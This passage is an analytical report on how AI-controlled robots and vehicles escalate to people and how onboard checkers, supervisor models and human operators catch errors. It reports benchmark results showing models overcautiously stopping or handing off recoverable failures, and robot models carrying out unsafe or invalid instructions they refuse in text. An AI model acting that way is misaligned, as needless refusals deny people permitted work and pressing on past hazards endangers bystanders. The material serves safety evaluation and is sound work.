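They were also overcautious. Opus 5.5 chose something other than "proceed" in 42.1% of the sequences that were safe to continue, and Astra did so in 26.3%. These figures count an unnecessary constraint the same as a needless stop, so some of the errors are mild.

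The choice between recovery and escalation shows both kinds of mistake:

| Model | Recoverable failures handed to a person | Failures needing a person that the model tried to fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 55.6% | 0.0% |

The safety training, on 40,000 examples, raised the small model's rate of complete answers on sequences from 13.1% to 27.4%. But when the model had to choose between recovery and escalation, the training mainly made it more likely to escalate. It stopped attempting repairs that needed a person, but it also gave up on more than half of those it could have made itself. Judging by the percentages, only 53 sequences needed a person and 99 didn't, so small differences between models mean little.

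Cui and colleagues generated the images with a video model because many of the hazards are too dangerous to stage. The correct answer is debatable in some cases. When three more experts labelled a sample, their majority choice matched the benchmark's answer for 94.0% of single images and 91.7% of sequences.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks have moved from testing whether models recognise danger towards testing how they act on it. The first version, described in *Gemini Robotics*, used questions about images and written scenarios to measure how often a model's verdict of safe or unsafe matched people's. ASIMOV-2.0, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, added video, more rare injury scenarios and tasks with physical constraints. ASIMOV-Agentic, the July 2026 benchmark, comes closer to testing escalation because an uncertain model has to request human help itself.

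A model may refuse a dangerous request in text but carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gives seven models, including Astra and Opus 5.5, the same five unsafe requests in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The requests include putting a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The paper concludes, in the rest of its title, that refusal "Does Not Survive Robot Control". Five requests are too few to estimate how often this would happen in a home, but they are enough to show that a refusal in text is weak evidence that a model will refuse when it controls a robot.

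### When a robot fails without giving up

A planner can ask a question in words, but many VLAs output only movements, so the closest they can come to declining an instruction is to hold still. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether eight VLAs hold still when an instruction makes no sense. It kept the scenes from tasks in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark, but changed each instruction so that it contradicted itself, named an absent object, described a false spatial relation or demanded something physically impossible.

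Each model attempted all 1,413 such cases from five starting positions, with and without a prompt to check the instruction first, for a total of 14,130 runs per model. Hou and colleagues paired each run with one in which the same model started from the same position but received the valid instruction.

The π0.5 model completed the original task in 94.5% of valid runs and 77.2% of invalid ones. When the instruction contradicted itself, the rate hardly changed, falling from 95.0% to 93.8%. OpenVLA's rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5%, which at first looks as if it had learned to decline.

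The arm's movements suggest that many failures on invalid instructions were failed attempts at the task rather than genuine stops. Hou and colleagues selected pairs of runs in which the model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one. For each pair, they measured how much closer the gripper got to the original object in the failed run, as a percentage of the same figure for the successful run. OpenVLA's average was 68.7%, and its commanded movements were only 37.0% weaker in the failed runs. In many of these runs, the arm headed for the original object but didn't complete the task, which Hou and colleagues call "Failed Persistence". The averages for the eight models ranged from 58.6% to 74.1%, although individual runs varied widely and some may have been genuine stops.

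A test that records only success and failure would score OpenVLA's failed attempts to grasp the wrong object as good judgement. Those attempts matter on a real robot, because the arm can knock something over even if it never grasps the object.

Telling the VLA to check the instruction first did not reliably help. With the extra prompt, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 20.8 percentage points on invalid tasks, but it also fell by 38.8 points on valid ones, so the prompt disrupted the model without making it more selective. Hou and colleagues used versions of the models prepared for LIBERO, and some may have learned to act on familiar scenes while largely ignoring the instruction. Even so, the results suggest that a robot should not rely on such a VLA to decide when to escalate, so a planner or monitor outside the VLA has to make that decision.

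### Catching a failure while the arm is moving

*VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger vision-language model to supervise a VLA that issues 15 movement commands per second. Every five seconds, the supervisor checks a camera image and decides whether to let the arm continue, start the next subtask or recover. If it chooses recovery, the arm holds still while the supervisor decides whether to resume, make a new plan, reword the instruction to the VLA, or use separate software to grasp or place an object. The supervisor has no option to call a person, so VoLo escalates only from a fast model to a slower one.

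On 126 simulated tasks, VoLo with Claude Opus 4.6 as supervisor succeeded in 41.8% of runs, compared with 12.6% for π0.5 alone. In a closer analysis of 90 runs for each system, 70 VoLo runs and 86 π0.5 runs hit a failure, such as picking up the wrong object. VoLo recovered in 38 of those runs and π0.5 in 11.

How well the loop works depends heavily on the supervisor. In 90 runs each, GPT-5.5 missed 44 failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 81, and the small Qwen3-VL-8B missed 89. Every supervisor, including Opus 4.6, misjudged whether a subtask was complete even more often than it missed a failure.

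Chen and colleagues also ran 14 tasks three times each on a real robot arm. VoLo succeeded in 18 of 42 runs and π0.5 in 6. A version of VoLo without the VLA succeeded in 19, so the results support having a supervisor but can't establish which of its tools matter.

The monitor is slow compared with many failures. A failure that begins just after a check can go undetected for up to five seconds, and a cloud model takes another one to five seconds to respond. The VLA can issue as many as 150 commands in that time. Chen and colleagues say the supervisor may miss fast failures and recommend adding quick local monitors.

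More frequent checks shorten the delay but create more false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly reports a failure 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. In a one-minute task, a check every five seconds would interrupt 22% of good runs, and a check every second would interrupt 70%. Consecutive images look alike, so in practice the errors would cluster and the increase would be smaller. In VoLo, a false alarm causes only a pause if the supervisor then resumes the task. It is more disruptive if it summons a person.

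An alarm also has to leave enough time to act, as the failed rescues in Nishio's handover experiments showed. Even a detector that correctly identified every failure could be of little use if it did so at the last moment.

Stopping is harder for a humanoid that must keep moving to balance, and Chen and colleagues note that VoLo's method of holding still would not suit such a robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2's ability to stop a robot near people may be useful as extra protection, but it depends on a reasoning model detecting the person in time. A successful demonstration doesn't make the stop safety-rated, because that requires assessment against a standard that limits how often the function may fail.

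### From the benchmark to a real machine

Problems are far more frequent in benchmarks than in everyday operation, so benchmarks make false alarms look less common than they would be in practice. Of the 152 EmbodiSafety sequences that showed a failure, 53 (about a third) needed a person. Opus 5.5 escalated 48 of those 53, but also 22 of the 99 that didn't need a person, so 31% of these escalations were unnecessary.

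If, in service, only one failure in 50 needed a person and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly escalate 18 out of 1,000 failures and needlessly escalate 218. More than nine in ten handovers would be unnecessary, and they would occupy the same helpers as the necessary ones. The model would still try to handle about two serious failures without a person.

Tests that use written questions and still images also ignore response time, so a model that takes eight seconds to recommend stopping gets the same score as one that takes half a second. Simulations such as ConflictVLA-Bench include movement, but they can't show how often a real camera fogs up, a cable catches or a worn gripper slips. An uncertainty signal that works on clean simulated images may fail to trigger in those conditions or trigger constantly.

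Real trials include such problems, but researchers usually run too few trials to measure rare failures. If a robot stopped correctly in all of 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. To show with 95% confidence that it fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, testers would need about 30,000 trials with the hazard present and no failures.

Most of these tests do not include a realistic helper. *LEASH* (2026), a study of robot safety checks, answers every request for clarification or permission with the same message, which gives permission to proceed but no new information. This keeps the comparison between systems fair, but it means a robot learns nothing by asking a good question. Ren and colleagues instead assume a person who always chooses correctly when the right option is on the list. A person who was tired or had a poor camera view might choose the metal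 bowl, and the microwave could then catch fire even if KnowNo had asked at the right time.

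## Studies of remote operators under delay

A remote operator sees the scene late and through cameras, and can't feel the vehicle move. Most experiments have studied remote driving, in which the operator steers and brakes. Robotaxi companies mostly use remote assistance, for which there is less evidence.

### Where the 300 ms figure comes from

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, warns that latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cites a 2019 simulator experiment by Stefan Neumeier and five colleagues. Neumeier's *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023) reprints the paper on that experiment in full.

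Twenty-eight licensed drivers, with an average age of 27, each sat at a steering wheel in front of three monitors. None had driven remotely before, and each practised for at most 200 seconds. The simulator delayed the driver's commands and the returning picture by 0, 150 or 300 ms each way, adding a round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 ms to the roughly 67 ms from the equipment. With each delay, the volunteers followed a winding road, wove between cones and parked, with no other traffic.

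| Median result | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed on the winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Increase in side-to-side drift, winding road | – | 11% | 35% |
| Speed between the cones | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Increase in side-to-side drift, cones | – | 19% | 32% |
| Workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

The increase in drift was statistically significant only at a delay of 600 ms. At 300 ms, drivers already rated the work as harder, and they steered more sharply between the cones. On the winding road, their median braking rose from 1.5 to 5.8 m/s². Parking did not differ significantly at any delay.

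The Senate report compares companies' one-way latencies with the 300 ms figure, but the experiment added 300 ms to the round trip. A company that reports 300 ms each way is closer to the experiment's 600 ms condition. The companies' figures also come from remote assistance, where the vehicle steers itself. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

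Neumeier and colleagues recommend a round-trip delay below 300 ms, though they think trained operators might cope with delays approaching that. They also say that 28 participants are enough to show a trend but not to support general conclusions. The simulation had no other road users, so the experiment couldn't measure how often delay leads to collisions with them.

The study doesn't support a single delay limit for all remote driving. With the longest delay, a driver on the winding road travelled about 5.8 metres between turning the wheel and seeing the result, compared with about 0.7 metres when parking. Speed isn't the only factor, because drivers had more trouble on the cone course than on the winding road, even though the cone course was slower. The cone course required frequent changes of direction, and drivers had to begin each correction before the previous one appeared on the screen.

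A more useful rule would tie the permitted speed to the current delay and the task. An algorithm in Neumeier's thesis lowers the suggested speed as latency rises and accounts for curves, braking distance and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

### What newer experiments add

Drivers may not notice a delay of nearly 300 ms. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) describes three simulator experiments in which 114 people drove through town and countryside with total delays between 74 and 289 ms. They met hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. Of the 88 people who had not been told about the delays, only three mentioned a change in delay. Others blamed stiff brakes, sensitive steering or their own tiredness.

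In two of the experiments, participants felt less in control with a 289 ms delay, but their measured driving changed little. Driving the same route several times may have hidden some of the effect. One participant admitted to braking wherever a car had pulled out before. That driver could compensate for the delayed video by remembering the hazards, which an operator on an unfamiliar street can't do.

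Jernberg and Andersson report on 18 people who drove a real vehicle around a test track from a remote station. The equipment's minimum round-trip delay was 155 ms, and the experimenters raised it to 295 and 495 ms. Preliminary results show a significant rise in mental demand and effort at about 500 ms. Some participants noticed that steering was harder and attributed this to wind at the track.

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) studied delays above 400 ms in *Driving Through the Network*. Their 25 participants, recruited mainly around a university, drove a simulator that took 413 ms to show the effect of a steering movement even without added delay. Participants made more steering corrections with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms, but their speed did not differ significantly.

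Crashes were more frequent with the longer delay, although the change was not statistically significant. At the lower video quality, the published rates imply 7 crashes in 25 drives with 100 ms of added delay and 16 in 25 with 300 ms. The estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high with the longer delay, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 7.55. At the higher video quality, the rates imply 6 and 15 crashes. A few poor drivers could account for much of the difference, so the study can't establish that delay caused it, but it doesn't show that the longer delay was safe either.

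Trautmannsheimer and colleagues suggest monitoring operators' heart signals to detect overload early, but their evidence needs checking. They write that the interval between heartbeats shortened under delay, yet their table shows both the interval and the heart rate increasing, which is impossible.

All these volunteers had little or no practice at remote driving. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, instead used six trained staff members, who drove 51 passengers in a simulator. Each passenger took one drive with a round-trip delay below 50 ms and another with an average delay of 300 ms, varying by 100 ms either way, and 2% packet loss. Before another car cut in, the vehicle crossed lane lines an average of 14.7 times on the good connection and 23.8 times on the bad one, where sharp steering was also more common.

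The training evidently didn't remove the problem, but six drivers are a small sample. The researchers also selected the most informative measures from 1,422 candidates, which tends to exaggerate differences. The simulator recorded nearly 15 line crossings in the minute before the cut-in, even on a good connection, which suggests that it counted many trivial ones.

New remote operators seem to improve with practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on real streets in Las Vegas and found that safety-related events, such as braking late for traffic signs, were most frequent among drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience. Laboratory volunteers who have practised for only a few minutes therefore represent experienced operators poorly, though they may be fairly representative of new recruits.

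In a real car, the steering motor adds delay that a better mobile connection would not reduce. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the combined delay from the network and the steering system reached 750 ms, and the researchers considered their vehicle safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 4.2 metres in 750 ms.

These results help explain why published limits on delay differ. Jernberg and Andersson found some earlier reviews in which performance suffers from 170 ms, and others that list acceptable delays of 250 ms, 300 ms for a skilled operator, or 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed. Researchers seem to agree that continuous driving is unworkable at delays above 700 ms.

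### Is variable delay worse?

A driver can learn to steer a fixed fraction of a second early, but that habit fails if the delay keeps changing. Neumeier and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found constant delay easier to handle, for this or similar reasons, but they could not confirm that finding in their own experiment.

The volunteers also drove on a separate road with variable delay, where the added round trip changed between 0 and 500 ms from one stretch to the next. Drift was higher than on the winding road, even when the delay there was a constant 600 ms. But the volunteers also drove faster on the separate road, at a median of 53 km/h, and the road had a different shape. The paper's results and discussion sections disagree about which constant delay differed significantly from the variable one. Han and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether variable delay is worse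 than constant delay, because it changed the average delay, its variation and packet loss together.

Drivers' complaints aren't a reliable sign of variable delay. With variable delay, 17 of the 28 volunteers named unpredictable delays as a problem, but so did nine with a constant 600 ms delay and three with no added delay.

Engineers can make a variable video delay constant by holding the faster frames until they are as late as the slowest ones. If frames take between 100 and 250 ms to arrive, the operator sees every frame with a 250 ms delay. This helps if the operator finds the variation harder to handle than the added delay, and that may well differ between parking and driving in traffic.

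### Reading a scene from video

Under remote assistance, the person's thinking time usually adds more delay than the network. The display affects how fast people understand what they see. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) compared watching 360-degree driving videos in a headset and on a screen. People wearing the headset responded faster and more accurately on a task that required choosing between responses. The task measured quick reactions, so it doesn't show whether a headset would help someone work out why a police officer is waving.

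Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise a 2022 experiment in which Hoffmann and others compressed video by different amounts and timed people's reactions. Heavy compression significantly lengthened reaction times. At a milder level, participants felt that the picture and their performance had got worse, but their measured performance had not dropped significantly.

People noticed bad video before it measurably slowed them, but often failed to notice delay in Jernberg and Andersson's simulators, so a control room can't rely on operators to report that their view is too delayed to use. It would be safer to timestamp every image, display its age and reject any answer based on an image that is too old.

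A prompt reply doesn't prove that a remote assistant has understood the scene. The same problem arises when a person in the driver's seat takes over from automation. Han and colleagues cite research on such takeovers that treats the time needed to stabilise the car as a separate phase, which varies with the driver. That phase starts when the driver takes the wheel. Like a hand on the wheel, opening the request or clicking a first answer is weak evidence that a remote assistant is aware of the scene.

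Attention can also narrow after a hazard. After the other car cut in, the operators in Han's study scanned the scene more widely if the connection was good, but their gaze became more restricted than before if it was bad. An operator whose gaze has narrowed could miss a second hazard, although the study didn't test this.

Operators who switch between vehicles have to work out the situation afresh each time. In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people guided automated vehicles past road works, with up to four requests open at once. This resembles control-room work more closely than driving one car does. A useful test of switching would compare operators' errors on the same scene when it comes alone and when it follows a different vehicle's problem.

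Even a short delay at each switch would matter in a busy centre. In the earlier example of ten helpers and 24 requests a minute, adding 2.5 seconds to each request would raise the average wait from 4 to about 15 seconds. Operators might shorten the wait by answering before they had looked properly, but they would then make more errors.

### Counting a person as a safety layer

Designers often make the mistake of treating human review as a safeguard without measuring how often the reviewer is right in the time available. Suppose a vehicle must act within ten seconds and its proposed action is wrong. The designer assumes that a person will catch 99% of such errors, but operators reply in time in only 80% of cases, and 90% of those replies are correct. They therefore catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the errors, and 28% get through instead of the 1% the designer assumed.

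Even if the vehicle can wait safely, the designer has to know how often the answer is right.

An operator's performance is harder to judge when the screen shows a suggested answer. If the machine's suggestions are right 95% of the time, an operator who accepts every one will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of the machine's mistakes and so add nothing to safety. The relevant measure is how often the operator is right when the suggestion is wrong.

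Suggestions may also save time. In the ten-second example, suppose that showing operators the machine's proposal raises the share of timely replies from 80% to 95% but lowers their accuracy on wrong proposals from 90% to 60%. They would then catch 57% of the errors instead of 72%. If accuracy fell much less, the suggestion would be worth showing. These rates are assumptions, and a company would have to measure its own.

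The wording of the question could have a similar effect. An operator who answers "yes" to "Can I pass the bus?" approves a manoeuvre and gets the car moving. If the question is "Is the bus's stop sign out?", the operator reports something they can see and the vehicle applies the traffic rule. The second question seems safer, but it works only if the vehicle has already identified which detail matters. An operator can answer either question incorrectly, and Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after receiving incorrect information from a remote operator.

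Public data on how often operators in working control rooms answer correctly are scarce, and simulator results can't replace them. A company could collect such data by adding recorded scenes whose correct answers are known to operators' normal work, at moments when no real vehicle would have to wait. Some scenes should include a wrong suggestion, and the company should time each answer from when the request arrives, so that the time includes the wait in the queue. It could also vary how each request is worded and how many others are open.

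As with robot trials, the test has to be fairly large. Showing with 95% confidence that operators succeed more than 95% of the time requires 59 independent scenes without a failure, and showing a rate above 99% requires 299. The test should include night shifts, poor video and surges in requests.

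## Published designs for checking AI commands before a machine moves

Even when a remote operator gives the right answer, software on the vehicle has to turn it into a path, and the path into steering and braking. Products differ considerably in what sits between a model's output and the motors. Most public descriptions come from the makers, so they are good evidence of what a company intended to build but weaker evidence of how well it works.

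### Robotaxis with a separate checker

The driving model in a Waymo car outputs a trajectory, a planned path with a speed at each point. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard validation layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so it is harder to verify than a fixed rule about stopping distance.

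It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is from the driving model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with two parts that feed a common decoder. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and the other, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. The decoder generates trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on the driving model's list of objects, it will miss any obstacle missing from that list. Waymo does not explain in either post whether the layer has its own perception or what the car does after a rejection.

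Checking distances and traffic rules has another limit. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the lanes past the fire may be clear, so such a check could approve driving through. The vision-language model is meant to suggest turning round.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a collision-checking layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the planned trajectory is safe or requires intervention (Zoox, 2026). According to a Zoox job notice, *Senior Software Engineer*, the system processes raw sensor data with a mixture of deep learning and geometric algorithms that people can interpret. It looks for obstacles along the intended path, a much smaller task than understanding a whole street.

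A Zoox patent, *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2021), suggests how the switch might work. A primary system sends two trajectories at once, its preferred one and a contingent one that, for example, slows the vehicle. A secondary system checks whether a trajectory leads to a collision, whether it fits the vehicle's current or previous position, and whether the vehicle can physically follow it. If the preferred trajectory fails, the contingent one is already available, much as in Black-Box Simplex. Zoox's robotaxis may work differently from the patent.

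Even with separate perception software, the two systems may use the same sensors and so share a blind spot. But if the main network fails to recognise an overturned trailer, a geometric algorithm may still detect a solid surface in the way.

A second system also helps only with the problems it was designed for. Zoox told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stopped or very slow vehicle could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying beside it and start moving again. A parallel system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but there is no impact to detect if the person was lying there for another reason.

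Zoox combines simulations, closed-course tests and road data to estimate how many miles its vehicles travel per collision, injury and death. The estimate allows for mistakes by remote staff, who can guide the vehicles but can't drive them. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. Zoox does not publish its fleet's current figure, according to The Next Web (2026).

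A Zoox vice president told Axios that three million miles of driving gave the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That is plausible for minor collisions, but three million miles without a death is almost no evidence about a fleet's fatality rate. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving over that distance would result in only about 0.04 deaths on average.

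### Two votes out of three

BMW has published more of the reasoning behind its checks than most makers. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the framework behind the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. They explain the braking check with a simplified design:

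1. A "comfort channel" drives the car normally.
2. Three safety channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar, track objects and calculate the distance the car needs at its current speed.
3. A channel requests emergency braking if an object in the lane is closer than that.
4. If at least two channels request braking, an arbiter overrides the comfort channel.

In the actual product, the comfort channel also applies safety limits, using all the sensors together. If the car violates limits calculated by at least two of the single-sensor channels, it switches to a fallback trajectory.

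Voting makes a rare failure much easier to test for. Suppose the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002, which allows for the small sample. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

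or about one in 90,000. Anyone who tested the car as a black box would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate.

Their other example sets the acceptable risk at one injury of a given severity per billion hours. A car meets a vehicle stopped partly in its lane once every 50 hours, and one collision in ten would cause such an injury, so the system may fail in only 5 of every 10 million encounters. Showing that directly would take about two million successful trials. With three equally good and independent sensors, each could miss about one vehicle in 2,450, and engineers could support that rate with about 2,450 encounters per sensor without a miss. Werling and colleagues warn that they sacrificed some realism for clarity in choosing such figures.

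The saving depends on the channels failing independently. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. If that made both miss the stopped vehicle once in 100,000 encounters, the vote would fail at least that often, which is 20 times the limit. BMW's framework calls for training each channel on separate data, but Werling and colleagues accept that using different sensors reduces shared causes of failure but doesn't eliminate them.

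A vote also needs a yes-or-no question. If three systems choose left, right and straight on, there is no majority. Mobileye, which makes driving systems for car companies, therefore uses an arrangement it calls primary, guardian and fallback. The primary and the fallback each plan a trajectory. The guardian checks the primary's trajectory without planning one of its own, and if it rejects that trajectory, the car follows the fallback's trajectory instead.

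For a braking decision, this gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote. If the camera (primary) and radar (guardian) agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar (fallback), which must agree with one of them. The failure probability is also the same. Let p, g and f be the chances that the primary, guardian and fallback are wrong, and assume their errors are independent. The car goes wrong if the guardian approves a bad plan (pg), or if it rejects a plan, good or bad, and the fallback's plan is bad (p(1 − g)f + (1 − p)gf). The total is pg + pf + gf − 2pgf, so a single mistake is not enough to make the car go wrong.

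Mobileye's fallback is a second complete driving system. It is harder to verify than the backup that the Simplex proof relies on, but it can drive on through a junction when braking would leave the car stopped in the middle.

Letting any one of the three sensors trigger the brakes would catch more hazards, but Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* reports that it would triple unnecessary braking. If each sensor raised a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions, the car would brake needlessly three times in 10,000. With a majority vote, it would do so about three times in 100 million, if the false alarms were independent.

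The guardian also needs a definition of a safe plan. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), provide one. For a car following another, the minimum safe gap is the follower's stopping distance, calculated as before, minus the distance in which the car ahead could stop. The 14.3 metres needed for a stationary obstacle falls to about 8.1 metres if the car ahead is also travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the car ahead hits a wall, it decelerates faster than that and the calculation no longer holds.

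Mobileye defends such assumptions by arguing that a car prepared for everything would crawl down every residential street. It wants regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable. Its claim that a car following the rules will never cause an accident applies to planning under those assumptions. Mobileye treats perception errors separately.

### A rule-based system beside an end-to-end model

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or steering commands. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes how NVIDIA's software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs such a model alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", a separate set of conventional sensing, planning and control software. NVIDIA presents rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking as guardrails around its AI models. Constellation Research's *A look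 at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator", which presumably chooses between the end-to-end model and the classical stack.

In the CLA, the software assists a human driver, who remains the last fallback. NVIDIA offers the same pairing for driverless cars, but experience with the CLA can't show how well the pairing works without a driver.

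The CLA has had more outside scrutiny than the robotaxi checkers. According to Kani, the inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, gave the CLA its highest overall score of 2025, based on crash protection and tests of whether the car brakes or keeps its lane. The score doesn't show which stack applied the brakes, or whether the classical stack would catch a rare mistake by the AI.

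### Is a separate checker worth having?

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems. The best argument for these systems is that a conventional pipeline discards information. If perception passes only a list of objects to the planner, the planner can't use a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder, whereas a single network can if it has been trained to. NVIDIA argues that a unified model also avoids overcomplicated pipelines and handles real-world scenes more holistically.

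Waymo has replaced many small models with a few large ones and trains the parts of its driving model together. The model still represents objects and road features explicitly at an intermediate stage, partly so that they can be checked.

Checkers also make mistakes. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of safety architectures, notes that designs with one simplified safety model of the surroundings are sensitive to false alarms and have limited fallbacks. Combining that model with the main one reduces false alarms but risks making the development of each depend on the other. If a checker examines ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, each car would have a needless intervention about every 28 hours, and a fleet with 3,000 cars on the road would have over 100 an hour. A less strict checker would cause fewer of these interventions but let more bad plans through.

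In favor of checkers, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh". As with Simplex, a company can keep the same limits while it retrains the driving model. A checker can also forbid habits that a model picks up from people. Mobileye's example is rolling through stop signs, which human drivers do often enough for a model to learn it as normal.

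Waymo's and NVIDIA's positions are closer than they appear. Waymo objects to *pure* end-to-end driving, while NVIDIA promotes end-to-end models but recommends guardrails around them. A checker can examine a trajectory regardless of how the model that produced it was trained. If the model outputs only the next steering command, the checker has much less to examine, because that command is little help in predicting where the car will be in three seconds.

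Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Waymo's post doesn't include the comparison behind that conclusion, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo favours also protect its head start. Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing how often the validation layer rejects a trajectory and what happens in simulation when the car follows the rejected trajectories.

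Based on BMW's calculations, a separate checker seems worthwhile wherever the required failure rate is too low to confirm by direct testing. How much it helps depends on how often the checker and the driving model fail together, and Waymo, Zoox and Mobileye don't report that rate in these descriptions.

### Factory robots: limits on any movement

An industrial robot arm normally has protective functions that work the same way whether a vision-language-action model (VLA) or a fixed program controls it. The main international standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the space around them.

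The AI's commands go to the robot's motion controller, which drives the motors. A separate safety-rated controller monitors the arm's actual position and speed and can stop the motors independently of the AI. Such controllers typically have two processing channels and stop the robot if the channels' results disagree. A common rating, performance level d, allows on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

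A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when someone breaks a light beam. There are three ways to carry out a stop:

- In category 0, the robot loses drive power at once, and mechanical brakes hold the joints.
- In category 1, the motors bring the robot to a controlled halt and then lose power.
- In category 2, the robot halts but the motors stay powered, and a safety function may monitor that it doesn't move.

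An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off.

Speed and separation monitoring lets a person and a moving robot share a space. Safety-rated sensors measure the distance between them, and the robot slows or stops before the distance falls below a required minimum. That minimum is the sum of how far the person could walk before the robot has stopped, how far the robot moves before it starts braking, how far it moves while braking, and an allowance for reaching in and for measurement errors.

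The table assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an allowance of 20 cm. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake from 1 m/s, and proportionally less from lower speeds.

| Arm speed | Person walks | Arm moves before braking | Arm moves while braking | Distance required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s | 64 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 109 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 28 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.9 cm | 51 cm |

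Slowing down lets the arm keep working with the person about half as far away. Most of the distance allows for the person's movement, so a faster scanner or better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to walk. The distance does not depend on how quickly the VLA responds.

For closer work, power and force limiting restricts how hard the arm can press or strike. This protects people better when the arm is padded than when it holds a knife, so the second part of the standard covers the tool and the task as well as the robot.

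These safety functions can't detect whether a permitted movement is a mistake. If an arm slowly and gently puts a metal bowl in a microwave with nobody within two metres, none of them will trip. Catching that error requires a component that processes information about the task, such as a planner that asks a person which bowl to use.

An AI model's ability to stop for people doesn't replace the safety-rated functions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature of its robot models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because none is a perfect barrier, and leaves users responsible for using their equipment safely.

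Futurum's *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI* describes a newer approach that makes sensors outside the robot part of the safety system. For example, a wall camera could see a person when the robot's own body blocks its cameras' view. NVIDIA has released its "outside-in" design only in early access.

### Humanoids may fall when the power is cut

Cutting the power at the end of a stop suits an arm with brakes, but it can make a humanoid topple. A rigid figure 1.7 metres tall and already leaning 5 degrees takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 metres in that time, so someone 3.6 metres from the robot could reach the spot where its head lands. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and fall differently, but the area at risk is still larger than its reach.

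The robot could kneel or sit before the power goes off, as a longer category 1 stop. This requires working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. The humanoid's balance system therefore has to be fail-operational for at least as long as the robot takes to sit down.

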